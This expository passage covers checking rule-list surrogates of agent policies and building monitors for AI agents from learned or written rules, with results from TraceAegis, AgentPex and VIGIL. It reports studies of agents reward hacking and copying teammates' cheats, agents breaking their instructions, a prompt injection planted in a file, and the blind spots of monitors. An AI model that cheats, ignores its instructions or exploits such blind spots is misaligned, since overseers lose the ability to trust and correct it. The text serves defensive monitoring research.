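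Counting steps instead of runs makes the omission even harder to notice. If every run had 50 steps and each cheat took one step, the description would be right on 99.98% of steps.

The 0.8% is also an average over 25 scenarios. It could come from a little cheating in all of them, or from cheating in 20% of the runs of one scenario and in none of the others. A short rule could capture the second pattern well, but only a breakdown by scenario would show which pattern occurred.

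All this assumes that the cheating has been identified correctly. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a language model to label whole runs and individual actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the labeller can miss cases. Any cheat the labeller misses counts as honest work, so a rule list that also misses it gets credit for a correct prediction.

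### Unfamiliar and altered states

Neighbouring steps of one run are often nearly identical, so test states should come from runs that were not used to fit the list. Runs from another week or another warehouse are better still. Even these may lack the states in which the list goes wrong, but an assessor who can query the agent can create such states and test the list on them.

One test is to change a single feature of a recorded state and compare the agent's action with the list's. If Rule 2 is right, moving a person from 3.1 metres away to 2.9 should make the robot's network switch from carrying on to yielding. If the network switches at 2.2 metres instead, the rule's threshold is wrong, perhaps because the log had few people at the distances in between. Changing a feature the list ignores is just as useful. Dimming the lights cannot change the list's action, so if it changes the network's,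 the list has left out something that matters. Some altered states could never occur, such as a robot at full speed in its charging dock, and disagreements there reveal little about the agent's behaviour.

An assessor can replay a language-model agent's trace up to some point, edit one message and ask for the next action. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much such a detail can affect what agents do. It covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

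A rule list fitted to solo runs could have high fidelity with no rule about cheating, then fail badly when the same agents worked as a team. Adding a feature for the latest message from a teammate would not fully fix this, because the rules would also need a feature for what the agent had seen on earlier tasks. On a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In some of Vaid's experiments, which changed only the label on the teammate's cheat, nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. A rule such as "copy what the reviewer accepts" would therefore have been wrong too.

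Knowing where a list disagrees with its agent is useful only if we also know how common those situations are. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted decision trees to networks that steer five drones over a grid in search of three targets. The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of held-out states. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% when another drone was close enough to risk a collision.

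The second figure does not show how often the trees are wrong in states that close to a collision, because the rate also depends on how common these dangerous states are. Disagreements make up 2.1% of all states, and 7% of that is 0.147%. If dangerous states made up only 1% of the total, the trees would be wrong in 14.7% of them, seven times their average error rate. If dangerous states made up 10%, the trees would be wrong in only 1.5% of them.

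Farooq and Iqbal also point out that their results apply to drones that start at random positions, not in a cluster or near the edge of the grid. A clustered start would put the drones in the crowded conditions where most of the disagreements occurred.

### Putting the list in control

In a closed-loop test, the rule list chooses the actions instead of the agent. A list needs this test if it will replace the agent or stand in for it in a simulation or proof. The test can reveal differences between the list and the agent that neither return nor agreement on recorded states would show.

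In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted a tree with at most seven levels to a network that balances a pole on a cart by applying any force between −3 and 3. They used random disturbances to push the network into near-failures so that the data would include its recoveries. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as the network had done, and its forces closely matched the network's on recorded states.

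The motion still differed. The network made small, smooth corrections and held the pole nearly upright. The tree could choose only among a fixed set of forces, so it kept switching direction, and the pole rocked between two angles. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this could cause severe wear on a real machine. Yet the error at each step can be small. If the network would push with a force of 0.01 and the tree alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, the difference is never more than about 3.5% of the full range.

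Counting how often each controller reverses direction reveals the problem. The count covers each run as a whole, so it also avoids Bewley's objection to moment-by-moment comparisons. The warehouse robot needs a similar check because, if its battery reading fluctuates around 20%, the list could send it towards the charger and back every few seconds, while the network might settle on one direction.

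Dahlin and colleagues found another mismatch in MountainCar. They tested ordinary decision trees with two to nine levels, and each extra level raised fidelity over a grid of 10,000 states. Trees with seven or more levels matched the network's average return or slightly exceeded it. But when the trees and the network started from the same 400 states, the gap between their returns widened slightly as the trees grew. The extra levels would therefore not have helped anyone use the tree to predict how well the network would do from a particular starting state.

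Farooq and Iqbal did use their trees as stand-ins. They translated the trees into a form that a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of stated events, could process. They then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results:

| Probability that | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| a drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
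| the team captures all three targets in time | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| drones capture a target together | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures are close, but the teamwork figures differ by about four points. The simulation is the best evidence of the networks' own collision rate, because the calculation applies only to the trees and to a simplified model of how neighbouring drones behave.

Fidelity alone could not have supplied that evidence. The two policies behave identically until they first disagree, so the network's chance of a collision can exceed the tree's by at most the chance of any disagreement during the run. This gives

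p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε

where H is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and a rate of 2.1%, the limit is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, or 420%, which is useless for a probability. To guarantee a collision rate below 1%, the trees could disagree with the networks no more than about once in 29,000 steps. The held-out set had 20,000 states, too few to confirm such a low rate even if the trees had made no mistakes at all.

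### Fitting the list again

To test whether a rule list is stable, an assessor keeps the network fixed, resamples the log and extracts the rules again. If the rules change, a reader should not attach much importance to their exact wording. Dahlin and colleagues define consistency differently, as stability when engineers retrain the network. But a retrained network may follow a new policy, and a faithful list should then change too.

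The usual method is to draw runs at random from the log, allowing repeats, until the new log is as large as the old one. The assessor refits the list, repeats this perhaps 100 times and counts how often each rule reappears. Drawing whole runs is important because drawing single steps makes the data look more varied than they are.

A penalty might require each rule to correct at least 40 of the 10,000 logged states. The robot's log has 50 emergency stops, so the list keeps the rule for them. If the stops were independent events, a resampled log would contain fewer than 40 about one time in 15, and the refitted list would omit the rule. In practice, stops often come in groups, so the number would vary more and the rule would be omitted more often.

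Two lists can be worded differently and still give the same action in every state. The assessor should therefore also run the refitted lists on a common set of states and record how often their actions match. If they nearly always match, the predictions are stable even if the wording varies, but a reader who relies on the wording may still draw the wrong conclusion about what the agent responds to.

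### Several lists that fit equally well

Sometimes more than one rule list fits the data equally well. The robot's log contains no state in which two of the three rules conflict, so all six orders match it. Testing the network on three altered states, one for each pair of conditions, is enough to find the order, if the network follows one.

Features that rise and fall together, such as the time of day and the robot's battery level, have the same effect. Chance adds further candidates, because a difference of five correct answers between two lists on a test set of 1,000 states could easily be luck.

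This freedom of choice also makes it possible to mislead. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues examined models that predicted income or reoffending and treated two groups unequally. They measured unfairness as the difference between the groups in how often people received a given prediction. They found that a rule list could agree closely with such a model yet appear considerably fairer.

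A high fidelity score cannot rule this out. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 250 of 500 from another. A rule list could match the model except for approving 50 more applicants from the second group. Its fidelity would be 95%, but it would show no gap between the groups, when the model's approval rates differ by ten percentage points. The list can be wrong about an even larger share of a small group. If a group makes up a tenth of all cases, a list with 95% fidelity could misstate half of that group's decisions.

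The same goes for collisions, cheating or any other conduct that occurs in a small share of cases. An assessor who wants to find out whether a model is fair or safe should measure the model's own decisions, not its surrogate's. An organisation that would benefit from a favourable answer should not choose which list the assessor sees.

### The same actions for other reasons

Even a unique list that passes every test so far does not show that the agent reasons by those rules. The network might send the robot to the charger because the battery reading is low, because the motors have slowed slightly, or because a long time has passed since the last charge. In ordinary work these occur together, so the rule "if the battery is below 20%, go to charge" fits all three. Changing them one at a time in a simulator shows which one affects the action, but not how the network gets from that input to the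 action. The network could compare the charge with a threshold, or it could have learned many separate responses that together look like a threshold.

Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, accept that studying an agent from the outside is inherently limited, but think it can reveal more than a list of actions. Their tree groups states by the agent's action, the return it goes on to collect, and how quickly the state is changing. They tested it on a simulated vehicle that can accelerate in either direction along a road with a wall at each end. In some regions of the state space, the action stayed the same but the expected return varied widely. A tree that predicts only actions treats such a region as one case, even if the vehicle is safe in one part of it and about to hit a wall in another.

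A tree that had to predict all three things equally well was less accurate about actions than a tree that predicted only actions. The difference was largest at about 50 to 100 leaves and almost disappeared as the trees approached 200 leaves.

### Can people use the list?

A faithful list is of little use as a description if readers cannot use it to predict what the agent will do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how well people could predict a model, though with linear formulas instead of rules. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. All the models made the same predictions, but some used two features and others eight, and only some let people see the formula.

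As expected, people were best at predicting the model's prices when they could see a formula with two features. But seeing the formula did not make them follow the model more closely when its prices were good. The model priced two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. Surprisingly, in the first experiment, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who could not.

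The later experiments point to information overload as the cause. When people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see its formula corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had before. When a note drew attention to the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The participants were members of the public estimating prices, so the result may not carry over to engineers reading rules about a robot. Still, it suggests that, as a simple precaution, readers should see the situation first and say what they expect the robot to do before they see the list.

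*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) offers a test that suits rule lists well. Participants received a model, sometimes a decision tree, and worked out its output for a given input and then for a slightly changed one. For the robot, a reader might work out what it does with a person two metres away and a battery at 15%, then what it does if the person leaves. A reader who overlooks the order of the rules will get the first question wrong, because the rule for yielding comes before the rule for charging.

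User studies are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two measures that need no participants. The time a computer takes to choose an action is a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrite each policy as a plain sequence of Python instructions, because efficient library code would otherwise make large and small models look equally simple.

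The team compared roughly 40,000 policies, and the ranking depended on the measure. Trees were easier to follow than neural networks when measured by decision time, which agrees with earlier user studies. But a small network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size, because a tree uses only one branch per decision, while reading the whole tree means going through every branch.

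These measures are useful for comparing versions of the same kind of list. They are less convincing for comparing different kinds of model, because a computer multiplies two decimals almost as easily as it compares them, while people find multiplying harder. They also don't capture the problem with the unusual apartments, where seeing more of the model made people worse at noticing its mistakes.

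Following one decision in a drone tree takes far less effort than reading the whole tree. Each tree had at most 15 levels, so following a decision takes no more than 15 tests. But each tree had about 1,800 leaves, and there was one tree for each of the five drones. At ten seconds a leaf, reading one tree would take five hours and reading all five would take 25. Limiting the trees to ten levels reduced fidelity from 97.9% to 91.2%. Farooq and Iqbal treat the full trees as objects for a computer to check, and suggest that human auditors look at extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. This is sensible, but the 97.9% fidelity was measured on the full trees, so the fidelity of an extract needs to be tested separately.

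### What a fidelity report should state

- **Purpose and version.** State what the list is for and which version of the agent it describes. Retraining the agent or updating its language model makes the old scores unreliable.
- **States.** Give the definition of fidelity, the source of the test states, the number of separate runs, and whether the fitting algorithm had seen any of them.
- **Baseline.** Print the score of the default rule alone beside the score of the list.
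- **Each action.** Report how often the list predicts the action when the agent takes it, and how often the agent takes it when the list predicts it. Give the counts as well as the percentages.
- **Disagreements.** Describe where they occur and how common those situations are among all states.
- **Altered conditions.** List the features that the assessor changed, and the conditions that nobody tested, such as teamwork or unusual starting positions.
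- **Closed-loop behaviour.** If the list will control anything or stand in for the agent, report its return, the number of unacceptable events, and how often it switches between actions compared with the agent.
- **Stability and alternatives.** Report how often each rule came back after resampling, which other lists scored nearly as well, where they differ, and who chose the published one.
- **Length.** Give the length of the exact list that earned the score. If readers will see a shorter version, test that version too.
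- **Readers.** State who tried to use the list, what they had to predict, and how they did on ordinary and unusual cases.

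## Building a monitor from learned rules

A monitor compares an agent's actions with a standard and raises an alarm when the actions deviate from it. The standard can be the agent's normal behaviour, a surrogate's prediction of the agent's next action, or a set of written rules. If-then rules can express all three, but an alarm means something different in each case.

### Rules for normal behaviour

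A normal-behaviour monitor learns from past runs that people believe to be harmless. An engineer builds it in four steps:

1. Collect traces of harmless runs and turn each one into a sequence of events.
2. Learn rules that these sequences follow, such as "after an emergency stop, the robot waits before it moves".
3. Test the rules on other harmless traces to see how often they break, and set the alarm threshold accordingly.
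4. Check every new run and raise an alarm if it breaks enough rules.

An alarm means that the run differs from the collected traces. The cause may be an attack, a malfunction, or a legitimate task that the traces did not include. Because the monitor needs no examples of harm, it can detect kinds of harm that nobody foresaw. But if the agent did something harmful in many of the collected runs, the monitor will classify it as normal.

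### A surrogate beside the agent

A surrogate monitor predicts each action from the agent's current observation:

1. Fit a rule list to the agent's recorded states and actions.
2. While the agent works, give the list the same observation at every step.
3. Compare the list's action with the agent's.
4. Raise an alarm when they differ, or when they have differed a set number of times.

When the agent and the rule list disagree, someone may have altered the agent, or it may have entered a situation its usual rules do not cover. The list may also just be wrong. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), which extracts rules from a network's individual neurons, describes a similar ambiguity. When those rules conflict, the neurons may be following incompatible strategies, or the interpreter may have made an error.

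The surrogate's own errors therefore set a minimum false-alarm rate. As calculated earlier, a list with 99% fidelity and independent errors matches the agent at every step in only 37% of 100-step runs, so a monitor that reacts to every disagreement flags 63% of harmless runs. Flagging only 1% would require 99.99% fidelity. The minimum is higher still if the agent chooses partly at random, because even the best list can only predict the agent's most common action.

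Waiting for several disagreements before flagging a run lowers the minimum false-alarm rate. With the same list, only about 0.3% of harmless runs contain five or more. But the monitor then misses an agent that does one harmful thing and otherwise behaves as usual. Waiting also doesn't reduce false alarms when the list's errors are grouped together. If they all occur at one junction, which 5% of runs visit and where the list is wrong 20 times per visit, the list's fidelity is still 99%, but the monitor flags 5% of harmless runs whether it waits for one disagreement or five.

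A surrogate can also be too faithful to be a useful monitor. The warehouse robot's four-line list disagrees with the network exactly when the network fails to yield to people standing still, so its alarms reveal a real fault. The longer list copies that fault and never raises an alarm.

*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) describes balancing fidelity and readability as a major challenge for surrogates that predict a policy's future behaviour. This is easier in a monitor, where the rule list can be long because a program checks the agent's behaviour against it. A person investigating an alarm needs to read only the rule that the agent broke.

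### Written rules

A written-rule monitor needs no record of normal behaviour:

1. Take rules from the agent's instructions, a safety policy or an engineer.
2. Translate each rule into a condition on recorded events, such as "no payment before the customer has confirmed it".
3. Check each action as it comes, or the whole trace at the end.
4. Raise an alarm, or block the action, when a condition fails.

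An alarm means that the agent broke the rule as translated. The translation may be wrong, and a real violation may be harmless.

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes between methods that learn from past data what is normal and methods that test explicit regularities in the current run. One method of the second kind looks for an agent that keeps repeating the same calls with similar content, which suggests that it is making no progress.

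### Short sequences of system calls

The clearest test of learned monitors involved ordinary computer programs. A program uses system calls to ask the operating system for services such as opening a file. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by short-range patterns in the order of these calls. The programs they monitored ran with special privileges, so an attacker who gained control of one could do serious damage.

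Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, explain a later version of the method with a trace of seven calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap. (The call mmap maps a file into memory.) A window of three calls slides along the trace and gives four distinct sequences, which the monitor stores:

- open, read, mmap;
- read, mmap, mmap;
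- mmap, mmap, open;
- mmap, open, read.

Suppose the sixth call in a new trace is mmap instead of read. Two of the trace's five windows, "mmap, open, mmap" and "open, mmap, mmap", are then missing from the store, so 40% of the windows are mismatches. The monitor can also measure how strange a mismatch is by counting the positions where it differs from the closest stored sequence. Both mismatches here differ in one position.

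They applied this to sendmail, a complex mail program. They sent 112 artificial messages of many kinds and recorded over 1.5 million calls, which contained only 1,318 distinct sequences of length ten. Sendmail used no more than 53 different calls, which could form about 10¹⁷ such sequences. Normal behaviour therefore included only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, leaving many others that an attack could produce.

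In nearly all the successful attacks on sendmail, on a printing program and on a file-transfer program, the most unusual sequence differed from the closest normal one in five to seven of its ten positions. One run of an attack called "decode" was much harder to detect because it produced only one mismatched sequence, which differed in two positions. The method also detected failed attacks and a mail-forwarding loop, which was an error rather than an attack.

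### How much normal data is enough

Artificial messages cannot show how many false alarms real users would cause, so Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over two weeks. When the monitor learned from 700 jobs, or three to four days of use, it raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Training it on twice as many jobs halved the rate.

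They investigated several of the false alarms and found an unusual event behind each. One user had tried to print a job so large that the disk ran out of space, and another had printed from a machine with a very different configuration. These events were harmless, but some were real faults an administrator might want to know about.

Normal behaviour also differed between sites. The team collected a second set of print jobs at the University of New Mexico. The two sets had only 141 sequences of length six in common, 40% of one set and 29% of the other. Yet both sets detected the one available printing attack almost equally well. With only one attack to test, the team could not estimate how many other attacks either set would miss.

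The researchers expected their monitor to miss some intrusions. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password can use the same programs in the same way as the real user. In a race-condition attack, an intruder gains access to a file before a privileged program has restricted access to it, and the program then makes its usual calls.

### Rules that predict the next call

A monitor that only stores recorded sequences flags every other sequence as abnormal, including harmless ones that the recording missed. In *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection*, Lee, Stolfo and Chan used RIPPER, the rule learner described earlier, to try to generalize from Forrest's sendmail traces. *Data Mining Approaches for Intrusion Detection* (Lee and Stolfo, 1998) describes the work more fully.

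In one experiment, RIPPER learned to predict a system call from its neighbours. One rule it learned was that if the third call is lstat and the fourth is write, the seventh is stat. (Both lstat and stat look up information about a file.) This rule held in all 12 training examples it covered, so its confidence was 1. Each violation adds 100 times the broken rule's confidence to a trace's score, so breaking this rule adds 100 points, while breaking a rule that was right in nine cases out of ten adds 90. The final score is the total divided by the number of sequences in the trace, so a trace does not score higher just because it is long.

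The rules learned from 80% of the normal traces, which contained about 90% of all the distinct normal sequences. The researchers then scored the remaining normal traces and 11 attack traces:

| Call to predict | Normal runs | Lowest-scoring attack | Highest-scoring attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 11 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 24.1 |
| Middle of 7 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 13.6 |
| Middle of 11 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 14.3 |
| Last of 7 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 24.7 |

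In the last row, normal runs scored higher than the two decode attacks, so no threshold could separate all the attacks from normal use. The rules are a surrogate for the program, and their errors on normal runs hid the weaker attacks. Lee and Stolfo suggest that the normal traces had no stable pattern at that position. Even when normal runs score low, the margin can be small. In the row for the middle of 11 calls, the weakest attack scored only 1.2 points above normal.

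Lee and colleagues found that attack traces in their better experiments contained many consecutive violations of rules with a confidence of 1, while normal traces contained almost none. A monitor can therefore ignore single violations and react to clusters, provided that the harm takes more than one step. The violated rules also show which calls were out of place, so an administrator knows where to start looking.

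### Learning what is normal or what is harmful

Lee and Stolfo also compared rules that describe normal sequences with rules that describe attacks. They learned both kinds of rules from the same normal traces and four of the attack traces. They then divided each trace into overlapping regions and counted a region as abnormal if most of the rules' predictions in it were "abnormal".

Rules for normal behaviour were better than rules for attacks at detecting new attacks. With sequences of 11 calls, the rules for normal behaviour marked at least 4.4% of the regions in every attack trace, compared with 1.0% in normal runs. The rules for attacks detected new runs of familiar attacks just as easily, marking 37.6% of regions in one of them, but they marked only 1.1% of regions in an unfamiliar attack, compared with 0.2% in normal runs.

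The way the researchers labeled the training examples complicates the comparison. They checked each sequence in an attack trace against all the normal sequences, including those from the traces set aside for testing. The experiment on predicting calls avoids this problem, since it used neither attacks nor the test traces for training.

The finished sets had 200 to 280 rules, each with two or three conditions. They are more compact than the original store of about 1,500 sequences, but not short by the standards of the earlier sections.

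Lee and Stolfo learned a short rule list for network traffic, with nine rules and 25 conditions in total. The rules predict which service a connection uses, such as file transfer, from its other features. A wrong prediction suggests that the connection is behaving unusually for its service. At first, this barely worked for incoming traffic, with wrong predictions for 4.7% of normal connections and 7% to 14% of connections in three recordings that contained attacks. After they added features about the previous 30 seconds, such as the number of failed connections, the error rate fell to 0.3% for normal traffic and rose to between 27% and 42% for the attack recordings. The improvement was smaller for outgoing traffic.

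All these monitors depend on training data that include nearly all normal behaviour. Otherwise, a mismatch may be harmless behaviour that was missing from the training data. Lee and Stolfo propose adding new runs to the data until they no longer produce new rules.

### Four methods on the same programs

Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, tested whether more powerful models would do better. They used larger and more realistic datasets, including 44.5 million calls from sendmail on a working mail server. They added training data until every ten additional traces contributed, on average, fewer than one new sequence. With sequences of six calls, reaching that point took 415 print jobs at one site and 4,190 traces of sendmail.

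They compared four methods. The most powerful was the hidden Markov model, which assumes that a program moves between hidden internal states, each with its own probabilities for the next call and the next state. For each method, they chose a threshold that caught about 95% of attacks or more:

| Method | What counts as a mismatch | Average share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stored sequences | A sequence that never occurred in training | 96.9% |
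| Sequence frequencies | A sequence that never occurred, or made up less than 0.001% of the training data | 96.9% |
| RIPPER rules | A sequence that breaks a high-confidence rule | 95.3% |
| Hidden Markov model | A call that requires an improbable step in the model | 96.9% |

The first three methods raised an alarm when enough of the last 20 sequences were mismatches. The hidden Markov model raised one for each improbable call.

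The hidden Markov model was the most accurate on average, but training it on the largest dataset took about two months, while the other methods took a few hours each. Using sequence frequencies gave consistently worse results than just storing the sequences. A few sequences made up most of the data, so many harmless ones looked suspiciously rare. None of the other three methods was clearly the best, and false-alarm rates varied more between programs than between methods.

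Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of what to record matters more than the choice of method, and that methods weaker than hidden Markov models are probably sufficient for this problem. The first conclusion fits the network results above. The second is less certain, because most programs had only one kind of attack and the team did not estimate the random error in its false-alarm rates.

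The team also points out that a typical trace has about 1,000 calls. A monitor that wrongly flags one call in 1,000 would average about one false alarm per run, so the rate per call has to be far lower. The surrogate has the same problem over shorter runs.

### TraceAegis: rules from tool-call paths

System calls are predictable partly because the same code produces them each time. Language-model agents are less predictable because they can perform one task in several ways and their requests contain free text. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to agents that follow a fairly fixed workflow. Its monitor reads the tool calls, including their inputs, outputs and order, from a gateway between the agent and its tools, and does not need the agent's prompt or reasoning.

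One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the valid symptom keywords, asks for recommended departments, then fetches a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may fetch the orthopaedics checklist before the psychiatry one or the other way round. TraceAegis learns from such paths as follows:

1. It gives each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in any normal path. It then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all paths. Tools that the agent uses in either order, such as the two checklists, end up on the same level.
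2. It splits each path into units with one tool per level. The example becomes "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics" and "keywords, recommendation, psychiatry".
3. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "if the complaint is knee pain, go to orthopaedics".
4. The language model merges rules that have the same sequence of tools. A second case with arm pain gives "if the complaint is knee pain or arm pain, go to orthopaedics".

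To check a new run, the monitor splits it in the same way and looks for unfamiliar units. If it finds none, a language model compares the run's details with the conditions of the matching rules. A run that fetches a checklist before looking up the symptoms fails the first check, while one that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the second.

The team tested this on the hospital agent and on an agent that handles purchasing requests. For each agent, they created 150 abnormal runs with unfamiliar paths and 150 with familiar paths but wrong content. These are the results with the language model that did best for each agent:

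| | Hospital agent (DeepSeek-V3) | Purchasing agent (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar paths caught | 141 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Familiar paths with wrong content caught | 148 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| The same, by the language model without TraceAegis | 113 of 150 | 13 of 150 |
| Harmless runs flagged, calculated from the reported scores | about 3% | about 6% |

The rules helped most when the path looked ordinary. The results also depended on the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the monitor flagged about 36% of harmless runs of the hospital agent.

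When the paths were not split into units, the language model mixed visits to several departments into one rule and left out some symptoms. The F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.965 to 0.756 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 for GPT-OSS-120B.

Another test used an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. The company's testers hid instructions in a file the agent would read, which in some runs made it write its report before checking the results. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such changes to the agent's path. This is encouraging for a working system, but Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for it.

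The second check is instructed to accept a match if at least one pair of details is similar and to tolerate extra details, so a request that combines a familiar symptom with a strange one could pass. The method also has to learn each workflow separately, and *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) criticizes its need for labelled templates for each scenario. The same paper mentions that a detector trained on 35,000 synthetic traces flagged 66.7% of harmless data, so good results on constructed attacks do not guarantee a usable monitor.

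### AgentPex: rules from the agent's instructions

An agent's instructions already specify much of how it should behave. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from those instructions and from tool descriptions. The rules cover what the agent may say, the order of its steps, forbidden sequences of tools and permitted inputs. A language model then reads each finished trace and scores how well the agent followed the rules. For an airline's customer-service agent, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps.

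In one run, a customer asked the agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. It cancelled the right two, so the task's benchmark gave it a perfect score. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. The agent had sent messages and called tools at the same time, which its instructions forbade, and had not checked that the cancellations had worked. It had also broken an instruction against subjective comments by remarking that the customer's itinerary now made more sense.

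The full test covered 424 traces from three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Claude completed its task perfectly in 58 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). The violations differed greatly in importance. Claude combined a message with a tool call in 128 of its 140 traces, which usually made no difference to the result. Only o4-mini changed customers' accounts without verifying their identity, which it did seven times.

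If AgentPex reported all violations alike, the serious ones would be easy to overlook. Sharma and colleagues warn of alert fatigue and recommend ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates. Duplicates are common because AgentPex can place the same instruction under two types of rule and penalize the agent twice for one mistake.

Broken rules only weakly indicated failed tasks. The score for output rules separated failed runs from successful ones with an area under the curve of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is unsurprising, since following procedure is different from getting the right result.

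The team checked 13 of the reported violations by hand and found no mistakes, but with so few cases the true share of correct reports could still be as low as about 79%. Evaluating each trace cost about two cents and took 139 seconds on average, so AgentPex is better suited to reviewing finished runs than to stopping an agent in the middle of one.

### VIGIL: rules that connect distant steps

Some violations can't be detected from any single action. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. The agent estimates how the camera has moved, then uses the estimate to mark moving objects. The rules require it to check the estimate before using it. In one run, each tool call looked correct, but the agent skipped this check and validated only the format of its final output.

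VIGIL enforces the written specifications of skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that an agent can load. It works in three stages:

1. It records each tool call as an event with an action, named inputs, an output and a status.
2. A language model translates the specification into formal rules over those events.
3. A solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold together, tests each rule against the trace. If the next action would break a rule, VIGIL can block it before it takes effect.

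The rules take a small number of forms. They can forbid an event, require one event before another, or require a response after an event. They can also require that two events concern the same object. In the video example, the rule is "before any step uses estimate *x*, some earlier step must have validated *x*". Checking a different file does not satisfy this rule.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 72 runs that broke their specifications and 80 that did not:

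| Monitor | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model that judges the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which permits or blocks single tool calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which applies rules to single actions | 34 | 12 |

The advantage depends on the kind of violation. On the AgentDojo benchmark, where most violations were visible in a single action, VIGIL and the language-model judge performed almost equally well.

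VIGIL still missed some violations and raised some false alarms. In one run, a script created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The specification required a check between these two steps, but VIGIL received only a single event, the call to the script. In another run, VIGIL flagged a change to one appointment because the language model had left out the word "bulk" when translating a rule about bulk calendar changes. When the researchers removed the inputs of tool calls from the events, the share of violating runs that VIGIL caught fell from 96% to 64%. Lists of only event names, like those Cho and colleagues used, would therefore be a poor basis for this kind of monitor.

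The team also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with skills that companies and open-source projects had published. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. Some were the agent's fault, as when it ignored an instruction never to overwrite an existing file. Others came from the specification, so an alert can be a reason to repair the rules instead of the agent. For example, one of NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries, so the agent kept submitting expensive computing jobs after failures. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

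### Which failures each kind catches

The main weakness of learning from normal behaviour is that the monitor treats a frequent unwanted habit as normal. Claude combined messages with tool calls in 91% of its traces, so a monitor trained on those traces would accept the habit and might even raise an alarm when the agent stopped doing it. A written rule detects the habit in the first run.

A monitor that relies on written rules misses violations that nobody thought to write a rule for. If no instruction had told the vulnerability-searching agent to check its results before reporting, such a monitor would have accepted the reversed order. TraceAegis detected it because that order never occurred in the agent's normal runs.

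| Situation | Rules learned from normal runs | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| An attack changes the order of steps | Alarm | Alarm only if a rule fixes the order |
| The agent habitually breaks an instruction | No alarm | Alarm |
| A harmless task is rare | False alarm likely | No alarm, if the translation is right |
| A familiar step has a harmful input | Alarm only if the rules cover inputs | Alarm only if a rule covers that input |
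| A script hides the harmful step | No alarm if the script is familiar | No alarm unless a rule covers the script itself |

The problem in the last row comes from what the monitor records. Recording system calls would have shown that VIGIL's archive script deleted a file, but would not have shown which check the specification required before the deletion.

*AgentGuard* (2026) combines features of both approaches. It learns from traces that people have identified as coding agent failures. It turns recurring patterns in these traces into conditional rules, merges the ones that overlap, and activates only those relevant to the current instruction. It can find rules that nobody thought to write, but like Lee and Stolfo's rules for attacks, it may do poorly on failures unlike those in its training data.

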